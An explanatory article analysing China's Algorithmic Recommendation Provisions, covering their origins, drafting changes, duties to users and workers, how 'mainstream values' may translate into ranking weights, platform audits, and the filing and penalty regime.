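# China's Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions as a state-defined value target for AI

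## What the Provisions are and what they require

The Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions ("the Provisions") are a Chinese regulation on software that selects, ranks or generates what people see online. Four government bodies, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued them on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. Companies that run such software must "uphold mainstream value orientations", meaning the values the Chinese state officially endorses. They must also explain their algorithms to users, shield children from dangerous content and protect couriers' rest time. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes China as the first country to put detailed, binding rules on common uses of AI into effect, beginning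 with the Provisions.

### Recommendation algorithms and value targets

A recommendation algorithm predicts how a user will respond to content. When someone opens a short-video app, the software picks a set of candidate videos from a much larger stock. For each candidate, a statistical model uses past behaviour to estimate how likely the user is to click, watch to the end or share. The software weights these estimates by type of response, combines them into a single score, and puts the highest-scoring videos at the top. What the user does next feeds back into the model. *用好算法，留存更丰富的文化记忆* (Guangming Daily, 2026) describes the everyday experience of watching a few videos of one type and then being shown more of the same.

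The weights can change which video ranks first. Suppose the model predicts that a user will finish a cooking video with probability 0.6 and share it with probability 0.02, while the probabilities for an angry rant are 0.4 and 0.1. If a share counts twice as much as a finished view, the cooking video scores higher, by 0.64 to 0.60. If a share counts three times as much, the rant scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.66. *效率之外，算法的伦理之思* (公羽, 2026), a commentary by a Fudan University scholar, argues that a slight change to one weight can redirect what a platform distributes, and that a platform whose first aim is to keep users on the app will favour provocative and emotional material.

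A value target is the standard that somebody wants an AI system's behaviour to satisfy. In a commercial feed the target is usually engagement, and the company expresses it through choices such as how much weight to give a share. Su Hua, co-founder of the video platform Kuaishou, said that there are humans behind the algorithm and so its values are theirs, in a remark that the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2022) reprinted. The Provisions add a target set by the government to the one set by the company. "Value target" is an analyst's description. The legal text binds companies, does not mention AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), and, as Sheehan points out, never uses the term "artificial intelligence".

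### Origins in news feeds and delivery work

The trouble began with Toutiao, a news app that ByteDance launched in 2012. It gave each reader a personal stream of stories, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the company should not push values on its users and did not need an editor-in-chief. Within weeks the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, answered that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief more than ever. In September 2017 its website ran three attacks on recommendation algorithms in three days, one of them about the "information cocoon", a feed that keeps showing a reader the same kind of content. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Sheehan's persuasive explanation is that the Party had always been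 able to hold some person responsible for the choice of a prominent story, and Toutiao had given that choice to software.

In 2019 Xi Jinping turned the complaint into a policy goal, saying "We must use mainstream values to steer algorithms", as translated in Vincent Brussee's *How Xi Steers Algorithms for China's Online Ecosystem*, published by China Observers. *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径*, by the Marxism scholar 万, also quotes the second half of the Chinese sentence, which gives the purpose as improving the guidance of public opinion across the board. In September 2019 the CAC published draft content rules along these lines. South China Morning Post's *China's internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote 'mainstream values'* reported that algorithms were to direct users to approved material on subjects such as Xi Jinping Thought, and not to recommend celebrity scandal, displays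 of extravagance or anything that undermined national security.

The Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem took effect in March 2020. They dealt mostly with kinds of content and gave users a right to choose without explaining what it meant in practice. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms among the internet matters that needed legislation over the next five years.

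By then the treatment of delivery workers had become a second grievance, unrelated to ideology. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of food couriers. Meituan and Ele.me, which together held 98 percent of the delivery market, used algorithms that set delivery times so tight that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet them. Some riders died. The article spread very widely. Ele.me responded with a button that let customers wait five more minutes, which many commentators dismissed as shifting the burden onto customers. In July 2021 seven agencies told delivery platforms to replace "the strictest algorithm" with a moderate one. Advisers who helped draft the Provisions told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry after it were the reason for the clause on workers.

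The CAC released its draft on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September. During the comment period, nine agencies, including the Central Propaganda Department, signed a broader policy document, the *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (DigiChina translation, 2021). It aimed to establish a full system of algorithm governance in about three years and urged officials to write algorithm rules faster. It also called for algorithms with abundant "positive energy", an official term for uplifting content that supports social stability and Party priorities. The draft Provisions were already three weeks old when the agencies signed, so the Guiding Opinions are better read as political backing for the Provisions than as their starting point.

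### From draft to final text

The CAC approved the final version on 16 November 2021, according to the official order, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021). Three more bodies joined the CAC in issuing it: the ministry for industry and telecommunications, the police ministry and the national market regulator. The text grew from 30 articles to 35. Graham Webster lists the main changes in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), the Stanford project's translation of the final text. A comparison with DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) shows several more.

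Five articles are new. Article 30 lets anyone report a violation to the authorities, and Article 34 makes the four issuers responsible for interpreting the text. Articles 13, 15 and 19 add duties for companies. Under Article 13, a provider that carries online news needs a news permit, may not generate fake news, and may not distribute news from outlets that the state has not approved. Under Article 15, providers may not use algorithms to unreasonably hamper other internet services or to engage in monopolistic conduct or unfair competition. Webster and Sheehan both trace Article 15 to the market regulator joining the issuers. Article 19 protects older users.

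The draft of Article 10 prohibited "discriminatory or biased user tags", the labels a platform attaches to people to decide what to show them. The final article still bars unlawful and harmful keywords from those labels, but it drops the ban on discriminatory or biased ones. Webster records the deletion without giving a reason. Article 4 retains a general principle of fairness, and Article 21 covers price discrimination, but neither explicitly prohibits a company from sorting people by, say, their region of origin when it chooses what they read.

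Other edits also softened the text. The final version dropped an explicit ban on self-preferencing, where a platform ranks its own products above those of rivals. It encourages, but no longer requires, the measures in Article 12 for varying what users see and making ranking rules easier to understand. The draft let users demand an explanation and a remedy if they believed that an algorithm had seriously affected their interests. The final text requires the company to explain and bear liability "according to the law", but no longer spells out the user's right to demand it. But the final text also raised the maximum fine and required companies to set up ethics reviews of their technology. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a commentary from March 2022, singles out the ethics review requirement for praise.

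The language on values barely changed between the CAC's draft and the final text. The sentence in Article 6 about mainstream values and positive energy is identical in the two Chinese versions. In Article 1, the promotion of "socialist core values" moved from the end of the list of purposes to a place ahead of national security. Four months of comment and bargaining did change the rules on competition, tags and remedies.

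### Structure, scope and legal rank

| Chapter | Articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| I. General provisions | 1–5 | Purpose, scope, responsible agencies, general principles |
| II. Information service norms | 6–15 | Value clauses, content controls, news, competition |
| III. User rights protection | 16–22 | Disclosure, opting out of personalisation, minors, older people, workers, consumers, complaints |
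| IV. Supervision and management | 23–30 | Filing, security assessment, inspection |
| V. Legal liability | 31–33 | Penalties |
| VI. Supplementary provisions | 34–35 | Interpretation, start date |

The value clauses, chiefly Articles 6 and 11, make up a small part of the text but were more important to why the regulation was written. Sheehan sorts the requirements into content duties, user rights and business practices, and concludes that content was the original reason for the regulation and that the other two were added along the way.

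Article 2 names five types of algorithm: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise recommendations, rank and select content, filter search results, and dispatch work or make decisions. The list ends with "and other such", so it is not exhaustive. In practice, it covers news feeds, short video, search and shopping recommendations, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026). The dispatch category also covers software that assigns orders to couriers. The Provisions apply only to services within mainland China. They therefore cover Douyin, ByteDance's domestic video app, but not TikTok, its international counterpart, although the two share most of their source code, according to Brussee.

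Article 3 makes the CAC responsible for overall coordination and the telecommunications, police and market authorities responsible for their own fields. Under Article 4, providers are to respect social morality and business ethics and to act fairly, openly and in good faith. Article 5 encourages trade bodies to write their own standards. The Internet Society of China (中国互联网协会), for example, published *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* for platform companies in November 2025.

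China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022) classes the Provisions as a "departmental rule", the kind written by ministries and agencies. Such rules rank below the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, which in turn rank below the statutes of the national legislature. Article 1 cites as its basis three statutes, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and one State Council regulation, the Internet Information Service Management Measures of 2000. Under Article 2, if a statute or State Council regulation has a different rule, that rule applies.

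In July 2026 the CAC published a revised draft of the Management Measures, the regulation one step above the Provisions, that would expand them from 27 articles to 94. MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026) reports that the draft would bring in duties from dozens of narrower rules, including those on recommendation algorithms. 第一财经's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) describes a new section on "intelligent information services" that also covers the rights of platform workers. If the draft becomes law, some of the Provisions' requirements will have their legal basis in this higher regulation.

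### Duties to users, workers and consumers

Under Article 16, a provider must tell users clearly that it uses recommendation algorithms and publish their basic principles, purposes and main workings "in a suitable manner". For example, Meituan says in its public filing that its software calculates four estimates of the delivery time for each order and gives the rider the longest. A rider or journalist can learn from this how the delivery time is chosen, but not how the software calculates the four estimates, so they cannot tell whether even the longest is reasonable.

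Article 18 forbids providers from pushing content to minors that might lead them to copy unsafe behaviour, and from using algorithmic recommendation to get them addicted. Providers must also offer versions of their services suited to minors. Brussee cites the "Cinnamon Challenge", a viral stunt in the United States in 2012, as an example of the danger, and credits strict rules of this kind with the very different content that children see on Douyin and on TikTok. Article 18 is unlikely to be the only cause, since it refers to duties that other Chinese laws on minors already impose.

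Article 19 covers older people's needs in getting around, seeing a doctor, shopping and handling official errands. It would clearly apply to an app that a seventy-year-old uses to book a hospital appointment. The provider must design the service with such a user in mind, and monitor for and deal with telephone and online fraud that might reach that user through it.

Article 20, on couriers and drivers, covers pay, rest, working time, rewards and the allocation of orders. It was already in the August draft as Article 17, though Sheehan at one point counts it among the additions to the final text. The draft clause covered the make-up and payment of workers' earnings and included a general duty to protect workers' interests; the final version names the rights to be paid and to rest among those that companies must protect. Its demands remain loose, and the detail has come later. In January 2026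 the CAC issued a trial list of algorithm practices that platforms should avoid, and by May, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026), Meituan, JD.com, the ride-hailing company Didi and others had announced 63 changes. Several platforms promised not to assign orders by a rider's age, gender or past acceptance of jobs, and fines for late delivery had largely ended. This is the regulator's own account, though the CAC also conceded that some companies fixed only selected problems or would not act until their competitors did.

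Article 21 prohibits "unreasonably differentiated treatment" of consumers in prices and other terms on the basis of their habits and preferences. The platforms addressed this in the same round of promises, undertaking not to charge two people different prices for the same product in the same conditions because of their browsing history, spending record or willingness to pay. That promise is more exact than the article, where the word "unreasonably" leaves companies room to argue. Merchants have a related protection under platform pricing rules of December 2025. *China TMT*, a bulletin from the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that these rules stop platforms from lowering a seller's ranking to control the seller's prices.

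Article 22 requires convenient channels for complaints and appeals, with a stated procedure and a time limit for replies. Such a channel can still be of little use. 财经杂志's *困在算法里的8400万劳动者，将迎来权益保障新规* (2026) describes a rider in Henan province who accepted an order, found that the shop was open but not taking deliveries, and cancelled. The platform fined the rider 50 yuan, then rejected the appeal because the evidence did not show the merchant's details. Article 22 refers to users and the public, so it is unclear whether a courier can rely on it. Draft labour rules of October 2026 would fill part of the gap by bringing platforms' appeal procedures under labour regulation. According to 郭 (2026), in *让数千万人走出算法之困，新就业形态迎首部专属规章*, the draft would also require a human to review any decision that affects a worker's major interests, such as a ban from the platform. It is unclear whether a 50-yuan fine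 would qualify.

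## How "mainstream values" become ranking decisions

A company that has to "uphold mainstream value orientations" must turn that phrase into rules its ranking software can use to score content, filter it or pin it to the top of a page. Six articles of the Provisions address this, but none contains a formula, quota or threshold.

### The value clauses

Article 6 sets out providers' general duty to uphold mainstream values and "vigorously disseminate positive energy", in DigiChina's translation. Providers may not spread information that the law prohibits, and they must take measures against "harmful" information, a Chinese regulatory category for content that is objectionable but not illegal. The article gives no instructions for content outside these categories.

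Article 8 bars companies from setting up models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and requires them to regularly check their models, data and results. It gives no measure of addiction, so it is unclear whether two hours a day on a video app would count. A company that trains its model to predict viewing time is not obviously in breach.

Article 10 prohibits platforms from recommending content on the basis of unlawful or harmful keywords in a user's profile. If someone watches sexually suggestive clips every night, the platform must not record that as an interest and use it to recommend more. The rule is workable when interests are stored as labels that a person can read. But many systems also store a user's tastes as an embedding, a long list of numbers learned from past behaviour, which can encode the same preference without any keyword.

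Article 11 is the most concrete of the six because it names specific parts of the service. Providers must actively present information that fits mainstream values on front pages and first screens, and in trending searches, selected topics, ranked lists and pop-up windows. They must also set up mechanisms for users' own choice and for manual intervention, which means an editor must be able to overrule the software.

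Article 12 encourages variety through 去重 (removing duplicates) and 打散 (scattering similar items through the feed). A platform that followed this advice would keep one of five copies of the same dance clip and put other material between the remaining dance videos. DigiChina mistranslates 去重 as "content de-weighting", which sounds like advice to demote content. The character 重 can mean either "weight" or "repeat", and here it means "repeat".

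Article 14 prohibits manipulation. This covers fake accounts, likes and shares, as well as using algorithms to block information, recommend it excessively, or rig ranked lists, search results and trending topics.

### What counts as mainstream

The Provisions never define mainstream values. The Marxism scholar 万 describes them as the dominant values in a society that has many, with the "socialist core values" at their centre. These are twelve official values, including prosperity, democracy, honesty and friendliness. The list alone is not enough to rank videos. A clip of a stranger returning a lost wallet plainly fits, but one of a builder demanding unpaid wages might fit under justice or might strike an official as stirring up trouble.

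The 2020 Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem (the "Content Ecosystem Rules") are more helpful because they list encouraged, illegal and harmful content. The encouraged list has seven entries, among them Xi Jinping Thought, Party policy, China's economic and social achievements, the socialist core values, and answers to public concerns that help people reach a consensus. The illegal list has eleven, including threats to national security, attacks on the memory of heroes and martyrs, rumours that disturb public order, and pornography. The harmful list has nine, including misleading headlines, hyped-up scandal, improper comment on disasters, sexual innuendo, gore, regional discrimination, vulgarity and a final catch-all category.

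The Content Ecosystem Rules also encourage platforms to uphold mainstream values by showing material from the encouraged list in prominent positions, and they bar harmful content from those positions. This is the closest thing companies have to a definition of mainstream values. Article 11 of the Provisions follows the wording closely but turns the encouragement into a duty. The link is still only implied, because Article 9 refers companies to the content rules for how to handle harmful material, but no article does the same for mainstream material.

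The lists settle the extreme cases, such as a speech by Xi Jinping, which is encouraged, and a pornographic clip, which is illegal. Most of what people watch, such as recipes, football and home tours, is on none of the lists. Some videos could be on two lists. For example, a video about a flood could be seen as answering a public concern or as commenting improperly on a disaster, depending on who judges its tone.

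The Internet Society of China's standard for platform companies, T/ISC 0091-2025, gives no numerical measure of mainstream values. A state research institute drafted it with Kuaishou, Alibaba and the companies behind Meituan and Didi. To uphold mainstream values, companies are to identify "quality, compliant" content and recommend it more, and to limit vulgar, poor and illegal content. The standard defines neither "mainstream values" nor "quality, compliant" content. Companies must also assess whether what they recommend is healthy and positive, but the standard has no scale for either. The metrics it suggests are coverage (how broad a range of content the system recommends), accuracy (how well recommendations match users' interests) and user satisfaction, and a feed could score well on all three without including anything from the encouraged list.

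### Weights, deletions and reserved slots

The simplest way to build an official value into a ranking is to add a term to the score. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that

score = predicted engagement + b × M

where M is 1 for favoured content and 0 for everything else, and b is the size of the bonus. A piece of celebrity gossip has a predicted engagement of 0.60 and a state-media report has 0.45. Without a bonus the gossip comes first. The report overtakes it once 0.45 + b is greater than 0.60, which happens when b exceeds 0.15.

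Somebody has to decide which items get M = 1 and how much engagement the company will give up for them. The content lists help with the first decision, but the law sets no value for b, so a company that chose 0.01 and one that chose 0.50 could both claim to uphold mainstream values.

A weight also affects different people differently, unlike deleting the gossip or reserving the top slot for the report. The table uses b = 0.20 and compares the reader above with one who likes gossip much more.

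| Method | Mild taste for gossip (0.60 against 0.45) | Strong taste for gossip (0.90 against 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.20 | Report first, 0.65 to 0.60 | Gossip first, 0.90 to 0.40 |
| Deletion of the gossip | Report only | Report only |
| Reserved top slot | Report first, gossip second | Report first, gossip second |

Article 9 requires companies to stop transmitting illegal content, remove it and report it to the authorities. On trending lists, companies can reserve slots for content they want to promote. Cui and Kertész (2022) report in *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site* that Weibo, China's largest microblogging site, has had a "positive energy" position above rank 1 since a redesign in 2021. A company can also push content down by giving it a negative weight in the ranking, and the person who posted it may never find out. Friedmann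 (2026), in *Great Disappearance Acts*, a legal article mostly about copyright, argues that the Provisions fall short on fairness, transparency and redress for people who lose visibility in this way.

At least one large Chinese platform has used an additive bonus of exactly this form. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. For about a week from 29 April 2022, the platform added a constant b to the scores of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. The bonus applied between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 percent of users, and stopped for each user after one such video had appeared in their feed. The researchers, whom the platform did not tell the size of b, sampled 100,000 users each from the treatment and control groups. Reminders reached 18.48 percent of the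 treatment sample and 2.26 percent of the control sample.

Late-night use then rose by 14.75 percent, although the campaign was meant to reduce it, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the bonus revealed more demand for celebrity content than the system had predicted, and that the system went on supplying more of it. These were celebrity wellbeing videos, so the experiment cannot show how people respond to official news. But it does complicate the formula, because a bonus changes the data the model learns from, so the report's predicted engagement will not stay at 0.45. If viewers keep skipping the report, the prediction falls and the company needs a larger b to keep the report in first place. The result also matters for Article 8, since a company that judged this campaign by its purpose would have concluded that it reduced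 overuse when it did the opposite.

### What the platforms disclose

On 30 March 2025 a bureau of the CAC hosted a session in Nanning on mainstream values and algorithms, where platform executives described their ranking to officials, state media and one another. 李, 雷 and 周 (2025) covered it for the news site Guangming Online in *今天，我们需要什么样的互联网算法*. Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, said that media outlets can label their posts "original", "rumour rebuttal", "thematic publicity" or "official response", among other labels. Weibo uses these labels to give original content extra weight. This is close to M in practice, though Wang's reported remarks include no figure for the weight.

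Wang also said that media outlets were the source of 96 percent of the social and current-affairs topics on Weibo's trending list in 2024, and that the number of media-hosted topics in the top ten grew by 90 percent in the second half of that year. Both figures come from Weibo, which presented them at a regulator's event during a government campaign on algorithms. The 96 percent figure is weak evidence of weighting, because news topics would mostly come from news outlets anyway and Article 13 restricts who may publish news.

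Weibo published a formula for its trending list in August 2021, and Cui and Kertész reproduce it. The formula adds a topic's search volume, discussion and readership, then multiplies the sum by the rate at which users interact with the topic's results page. It has no term for official values, but they can still affect the ranking indirectly, because giving a media post extra weight should bring it more readers and so raise the topic's readership.

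Kuaishou's co-founder Yang Yuanxi told the Nanning audience that the company had built a "positive energy" network around mainstream media and government accounts, and used its algorithm to extend their reach. Sixth Tone's *Positive Spin* reported that the company planned to spend 100 billion yuan ($13.6 billion) in traffic and 1 billion yuan in cash on trustworthy, high-quality content in 2025. Traffic here means exposure that Kuaishou could have given to other content. With a sum this large, b was probably large for some accounts, but we can't tell from the total how much of the exposure was for official content.

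Douyin's president, Han Shangyou, said that users soon tire of a feed with only one kind of content, so Douyin uses a model with more than 100 objectives and takes more account of what people search for. TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025) reported that the company launched a website explaining its algorithm on the same day. A year later the site added an interactive demonstration, in which visitors can drag a slider to add random variation and watch a uniform list become a mixed one, according to 环球网's *抖音上线"算法体验"小程序* (2026). The demonstration is a fair illustration of Article 12 in practice. None of the steps 环球网 describes gives weight to official content. Some of the model's objectives may do so, but Han presented them as a remedy for repetition.

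Article 6 is arguably too vague to obey, because a company cannot test its feed against an undefined phrase and an official can find fault with almost any feed afterwards. Companies have worked around this by favouring certain accounts, accepting labels from media outlets and leaving doubtful cases to editors. 万, who wants mainstream content to get more weight, also wants strong manual intervention, arguing that platform algorithms recognise labels but cannot judge content accurately. These workarounds succeed for M, at least in the clear cases, but do not help with b. A company may learn from an official's complaint that its trending list had too much celebrity news, but no published rule specifies how much would have been acceptable.

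### Audits of Chinese feeds

Outsiders cannot see the ranking weights, but they can look for their effects. Cui and Kertész recorded Weibo's trending list every five minutes between May and September 2020 and counted how many different hashtags appeared at each rank. If popularity alone determined rank, the count should change smoothly from one rank to the next. Instead, it dropped sharply at ranks 8, 16, 28 and 33. They reproduced such a dip in a simulation that made it hard for topics to move past a chosen rank. Hashtags that stayed for more than two hours at ranks 8, 28 and 33 were disproportionately about international politics.

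Cui and Kertész also found that almost no new topics joined the list between midnight and 7 a.m., a sharper drop than user activity would produce. They think Weibo is the most likely cause of the anomalies, since an outsider would struggle to place topics at exact ranks, but they could not establish a motive. This is good evidence of intervention, and it predates Article 11 by well over a year.

*Unveiling the making of trending topics on a digital platform* followed 2,386 trending Weibo topics from January 2022, also before the Provisions took effect. Topics stayed on the trending list for a median of 6.28 hours. Those that grew out of outside events or media coverage stayed longer, and political topics also tended to last relatively long. Either a ranking bonus for media content or lasting public interest would produce this pattern.

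The best recent evidence comes from Bilibili, a video platform dominated by entertainment. *Recommending the State* (Lu, Liu and Zhou, 2026) reports an audit presented at a conference in Cape Town. The details here come from media scholar Axel Bruns's notes on the talk, *Impacts of Social Media Algorithms on The Amplification of Chinese State Propaganda* (2026). The team collected the 100 trending videos every hour for 91 days, the top ten recommendations attached to each, and homepage videos from 195 state accounts and 193 matched non-state accounts. When a trending video came from a state account, more than 80 percent of the recommended videos did too. The share was lower for entertainment than for politics. In simulations of a viewer who kept following recommendations, state news led to more state news for many steps, while chains that began with non-state videos diversified sooner.

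Lu and colleagues conclude that the platform's curation systematically reinforces state content. The numbers support that description, but they do not establish that a value weight causes the pattern. A recommender with b set to zero might produce a similar pattern, because people who watch one state broadcaster's news clip may well watch another.

State accounts also post more than state messaging. Lu and Pan, in *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos*, found that government-affiliated accounts produced a large share of trending videos, but that most of those accounts' videos were not propaganda in the traditional sense. If a platform sets M by who owns the account, some of the bonus will go to videos that carry no state messaging, such as a police station's dog videos.

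None of these audits compares the same feed before and after March 2022, and none was done with access to a platform's weights. They show that state content is prominent and that somebody intervened in at least one major list, but they cannot show how much of this is due to the Provisions.

### Intervention required and intervention forbidden

Article 11 requires companies to be able to intervene manually and to put mainstream content on trending lists. Article 14 forbids them to manipulate lists or control trending topics. The two articles conflict, partly because of how Article 14 is translated. In DigiChina's English translation, "influencing online public opinion, or evading supervision" is a separate offence at the end of the article. The Chinese reads more naturally as a single offence of interfering with what people see in order to influence opinion or escape supervision.

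That reading narrows the conflict but does not remove it, because Article 11 is also meant to influence opinion. Xi Jinping's stated aim in calling for mainstream values to steer algorithms was to guide public opinion better. In practice, whether an editor may override what users are searching for depends on whose purpose the change serves. An editor who moves a report on rural development to the top of the list is carrying out Article 11, while one who buries a scandal about the platform's largest shareholder, or secretly sells a place on the list to a film studio, is breaking Article 14.

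T/ISC 0091-2025 contains the same combination. Trending lists must be objective and fair in content and order, but companies must also filter out whatever policy documents treat as unsuitable for wide publicity. This is difficult when a company has to guess what officials want. For example, it might remove a topic about a factory accident because it expects officials to dislike the topic. If they do, the company has managed its list responsibly, but if they wanted the accident discussed, it has blocked information.

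### What users can refuse

Article 17 requires providers to offer users either a version of the service that does not use their personal characteristics or a convenient switch that turns algorithmic recommendation off. Providers must also let users choose or delete the tags attached to them. Because either of the first two options is enough, a platform can offer an unpersonalised feed, which is still ranked, instead of the switch.

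In the illustrative formula, opting out replaces the user's own predicted engagement with the average across users. The bonus for favoured content stays, because it does not depend on anyone's personal characteristics. Opting out can increase the bonus's effect. For the reader with a strong taste for gossip, gossip ranked first by 0.90 to 0.40. If the platform instead uses average scores of 0.60 for gossip and 0.45 for the state-media report, the same bonus of 0.20 puts the report first.

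Platforms have since added finer controls. Dou (2025), in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down on Info*, reported a new Douyin feature for assessing one's content preferences. T/ISC 0091-2025 recommends letting users adjust how strongly the system promotes each type of content. A user with such a control might reduce current affairs in a personal feed, but Article 11 would still apply to the front page and the trending list.

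Researchers have tested how opting out of personalisation affects overuse and polarisation. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers paid Douyin users either to turn off personalisation or to stop using the app for four weeks. Those who turned it off used Douyin less afterwards and reported working or studying more efficiently, but their opinions did not become more or less polarised. *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022), which appears to be the registration of the same experiment, specifies that participants would log out of their accounts to stop the algorithm.

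A later pilot trial, *Information Nudge and Its Effects on Douyin's Disabling Personalized Recommendation Algorithm Function* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025), planned to recruit 1,200 users in three groups of 400. Two groups would read about the benefits of switching personalisation off, in different orders, and the third would read something irrelevant. The main outcomes are whether people use the switch and how long they spend on the app. The registration has no results and does not list exposure to official content as an outcome, so the trial does not test the value clauses. A researcher could measure that exposure with few resources by asking volunteers to record the first hundred items in their feeds before and after they opt out.

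## How the rules are supervised and enforced

The CAC supervises recommendation algorithms by requiring companies to register them and by running campaigns in which officials tell platforms what to fix. Fines have played little visible part. The Provisions set a fine for breaches such as failing to register an algorithm, but none for failing to uphold mainstream values.

### Filing an algorithm

Article 24 requires a company that runs a recommendation service, such as a short-video app with a personalised feed, to file its algorithm with the CAC if the service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The Provisions define neither phrase, but together they roughly mean that people could use the service to sway opinion or organise others. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compare the Chinese and British registers in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*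 and report that in practice every AI service open to the Chinese public has to file. Meituan has even filed the software that sets couriers' delivery times, which has no obvious connection with public opinion.

The company has 10 working days from launch to submit its name, the service's form and field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. Through its online form, the CAC also asks for identity documents for the person responsible for the algorithm, the number of monthly users, and details of the product's controls for personalisation and for young users.

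The self-assessment report is the most important of these documents. The company writes it on the CAC's template for that type of algorithm. According to Pi and colleagues, the requirements for recommendation and ranking focus on bias, manipulation and users' autonomy, while those for generative AI focus on national security, misinformation and harmful output. One subject is "content ecosystem governance", which is probably where a platform would explain how it promotes mainstream content.

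The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to decide. If the papers are complete, it must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. If they are incomplete, it must refuse and give its reasons. Article 25 contains no other test, so as written it does not let officials refuse a complete filing because of the feed's content. A company that files on the last permitted day and waits the full 30 days could run its service for 40 working days before it has a number. Once it has a number, the company must display it in the app, report any change to the filed information within 10 working days, and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

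Officials and app stores appear to apply the filing rule more strictly than it is written. Article 24 sets the filing deadline from the date of launch, but Pi and colleagues call the system "pre-market approval" and note that some app stores now demand a filing number before they list an app. The lawyer 蔡, in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, likewise tells companies that they must submit their security reports and pass a review before launch. 刘 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, describes the legal nature of filing as disputed and argues that it should count as a factual record. If filing is only a record, a company whose papers the CAC rejects can arguably keep its app running while it fixes them, but if filing is an approval, the company has to wait until it is approved to run the app.

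Services that must file must also carry out a security assessment under Article 27. Article 28 lets the authorities assess an algorithm themselves and set a deadline for correcting problems, and companies must keep network records and give inspectors technical help. Article 23 requires the CAC to grade providers by their influence on public opinion, the type of content they carry, how many users they have, how important their data is and how much they interfere in what users do. A video app with 400 million daily users should therefore get more attention than a hobby forum.

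### What the register contains

The CAC began publishing accepted filings in August 2022. By November 2025, Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities. Generative AI services made up 67.3 percent of the entries, and another 20 percent were for generative AI technical support, meaning systems one company supplies to another. Generative AI became subject to filing under rules issued after the Provisions, and large models also go through a separate track.

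That leaves only about 740 entries for all the algorithms that recommend, rank, search, filter or dispatch. One entry can cover a feed that hundreds of millions of people use, so the number of entries is a poor measure of the algorithms' reach. About 76 percent of the entities had filed a single algorithm, while Tencent had filed 33, ByteDance 23 and Baidu 19.

The public sees much less than the CAC does. Each public entry gives the algorithm's name and category, the company, the app, the main purpose and the filing number, and companies also write a plain-language description for publication. The CAC releases the entries in batches as Word documents, with no search page, so a researcher who wants to compare every news feed in China must first download the files and build a database. The CAC keeps the technical details, and Article 29 forbids officials to disclose trade secrets. If a company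 has told the CAC how large a bonus it gives to official content, the public register does not show the figure.

Pi and colleagues do not measure whether the register is effective, and they are unsure whether the authorities can verify such detailed submissions. Article 33 allows the CAC to cancel a filing that a company obtained with false materials, but someone must first discover that the materials are false.

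The growth of the register is poor evidence of compliance, because some companies may have filed to get a subsidy. Shenzhen offers companies up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, ten times the largest fine that the Provisions allow for failing to file.

### Which breaches carry a fine

Article 31 sets penalties for some duties. Article 32 leaves the others to "relevant laws, administrative regulations, and departmental rules", in DigiChina's translation.

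| Duty | Articles | Source of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Review algorithms and avoid addictive models | 7, 8 | Article 31 |
| Keep unlawful and harmful keywords out of user profiles | 10 | Article 31 |
| Refrain from manipulating lists, likes and accounts | 14 | Article 31 |
| Explain the algorithm, offer an opt-out, handle complaints | 16, 17, 22 | Article 31 |
| File the algorithm and display its number | 24, 26 | Article 31 |
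| Uphold mainstream values | 6 | Other rules |
| Put mainstream content in prominent positions | 11 | Other rules |
| Protect minors, older people, workers and consumers | 18–21 | Other rules |
| Carry out a security assessment | 27 | Other rules |

Under Article 31, the authorities first issue a warning or public criticism and order the company to correct the problem. They suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) only if the company refuses or the case is serious. If a statute or State Council regulation already sets a penalty for the same conduct, that penalty applies instead.

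Under the Provisions, a platform can be fined for refusing to display its filing number but not for filling its front page with gossip, unless another rule provides for a fine. This is odd for a regulation whose first requirement is that platforms uphold mainstream values.

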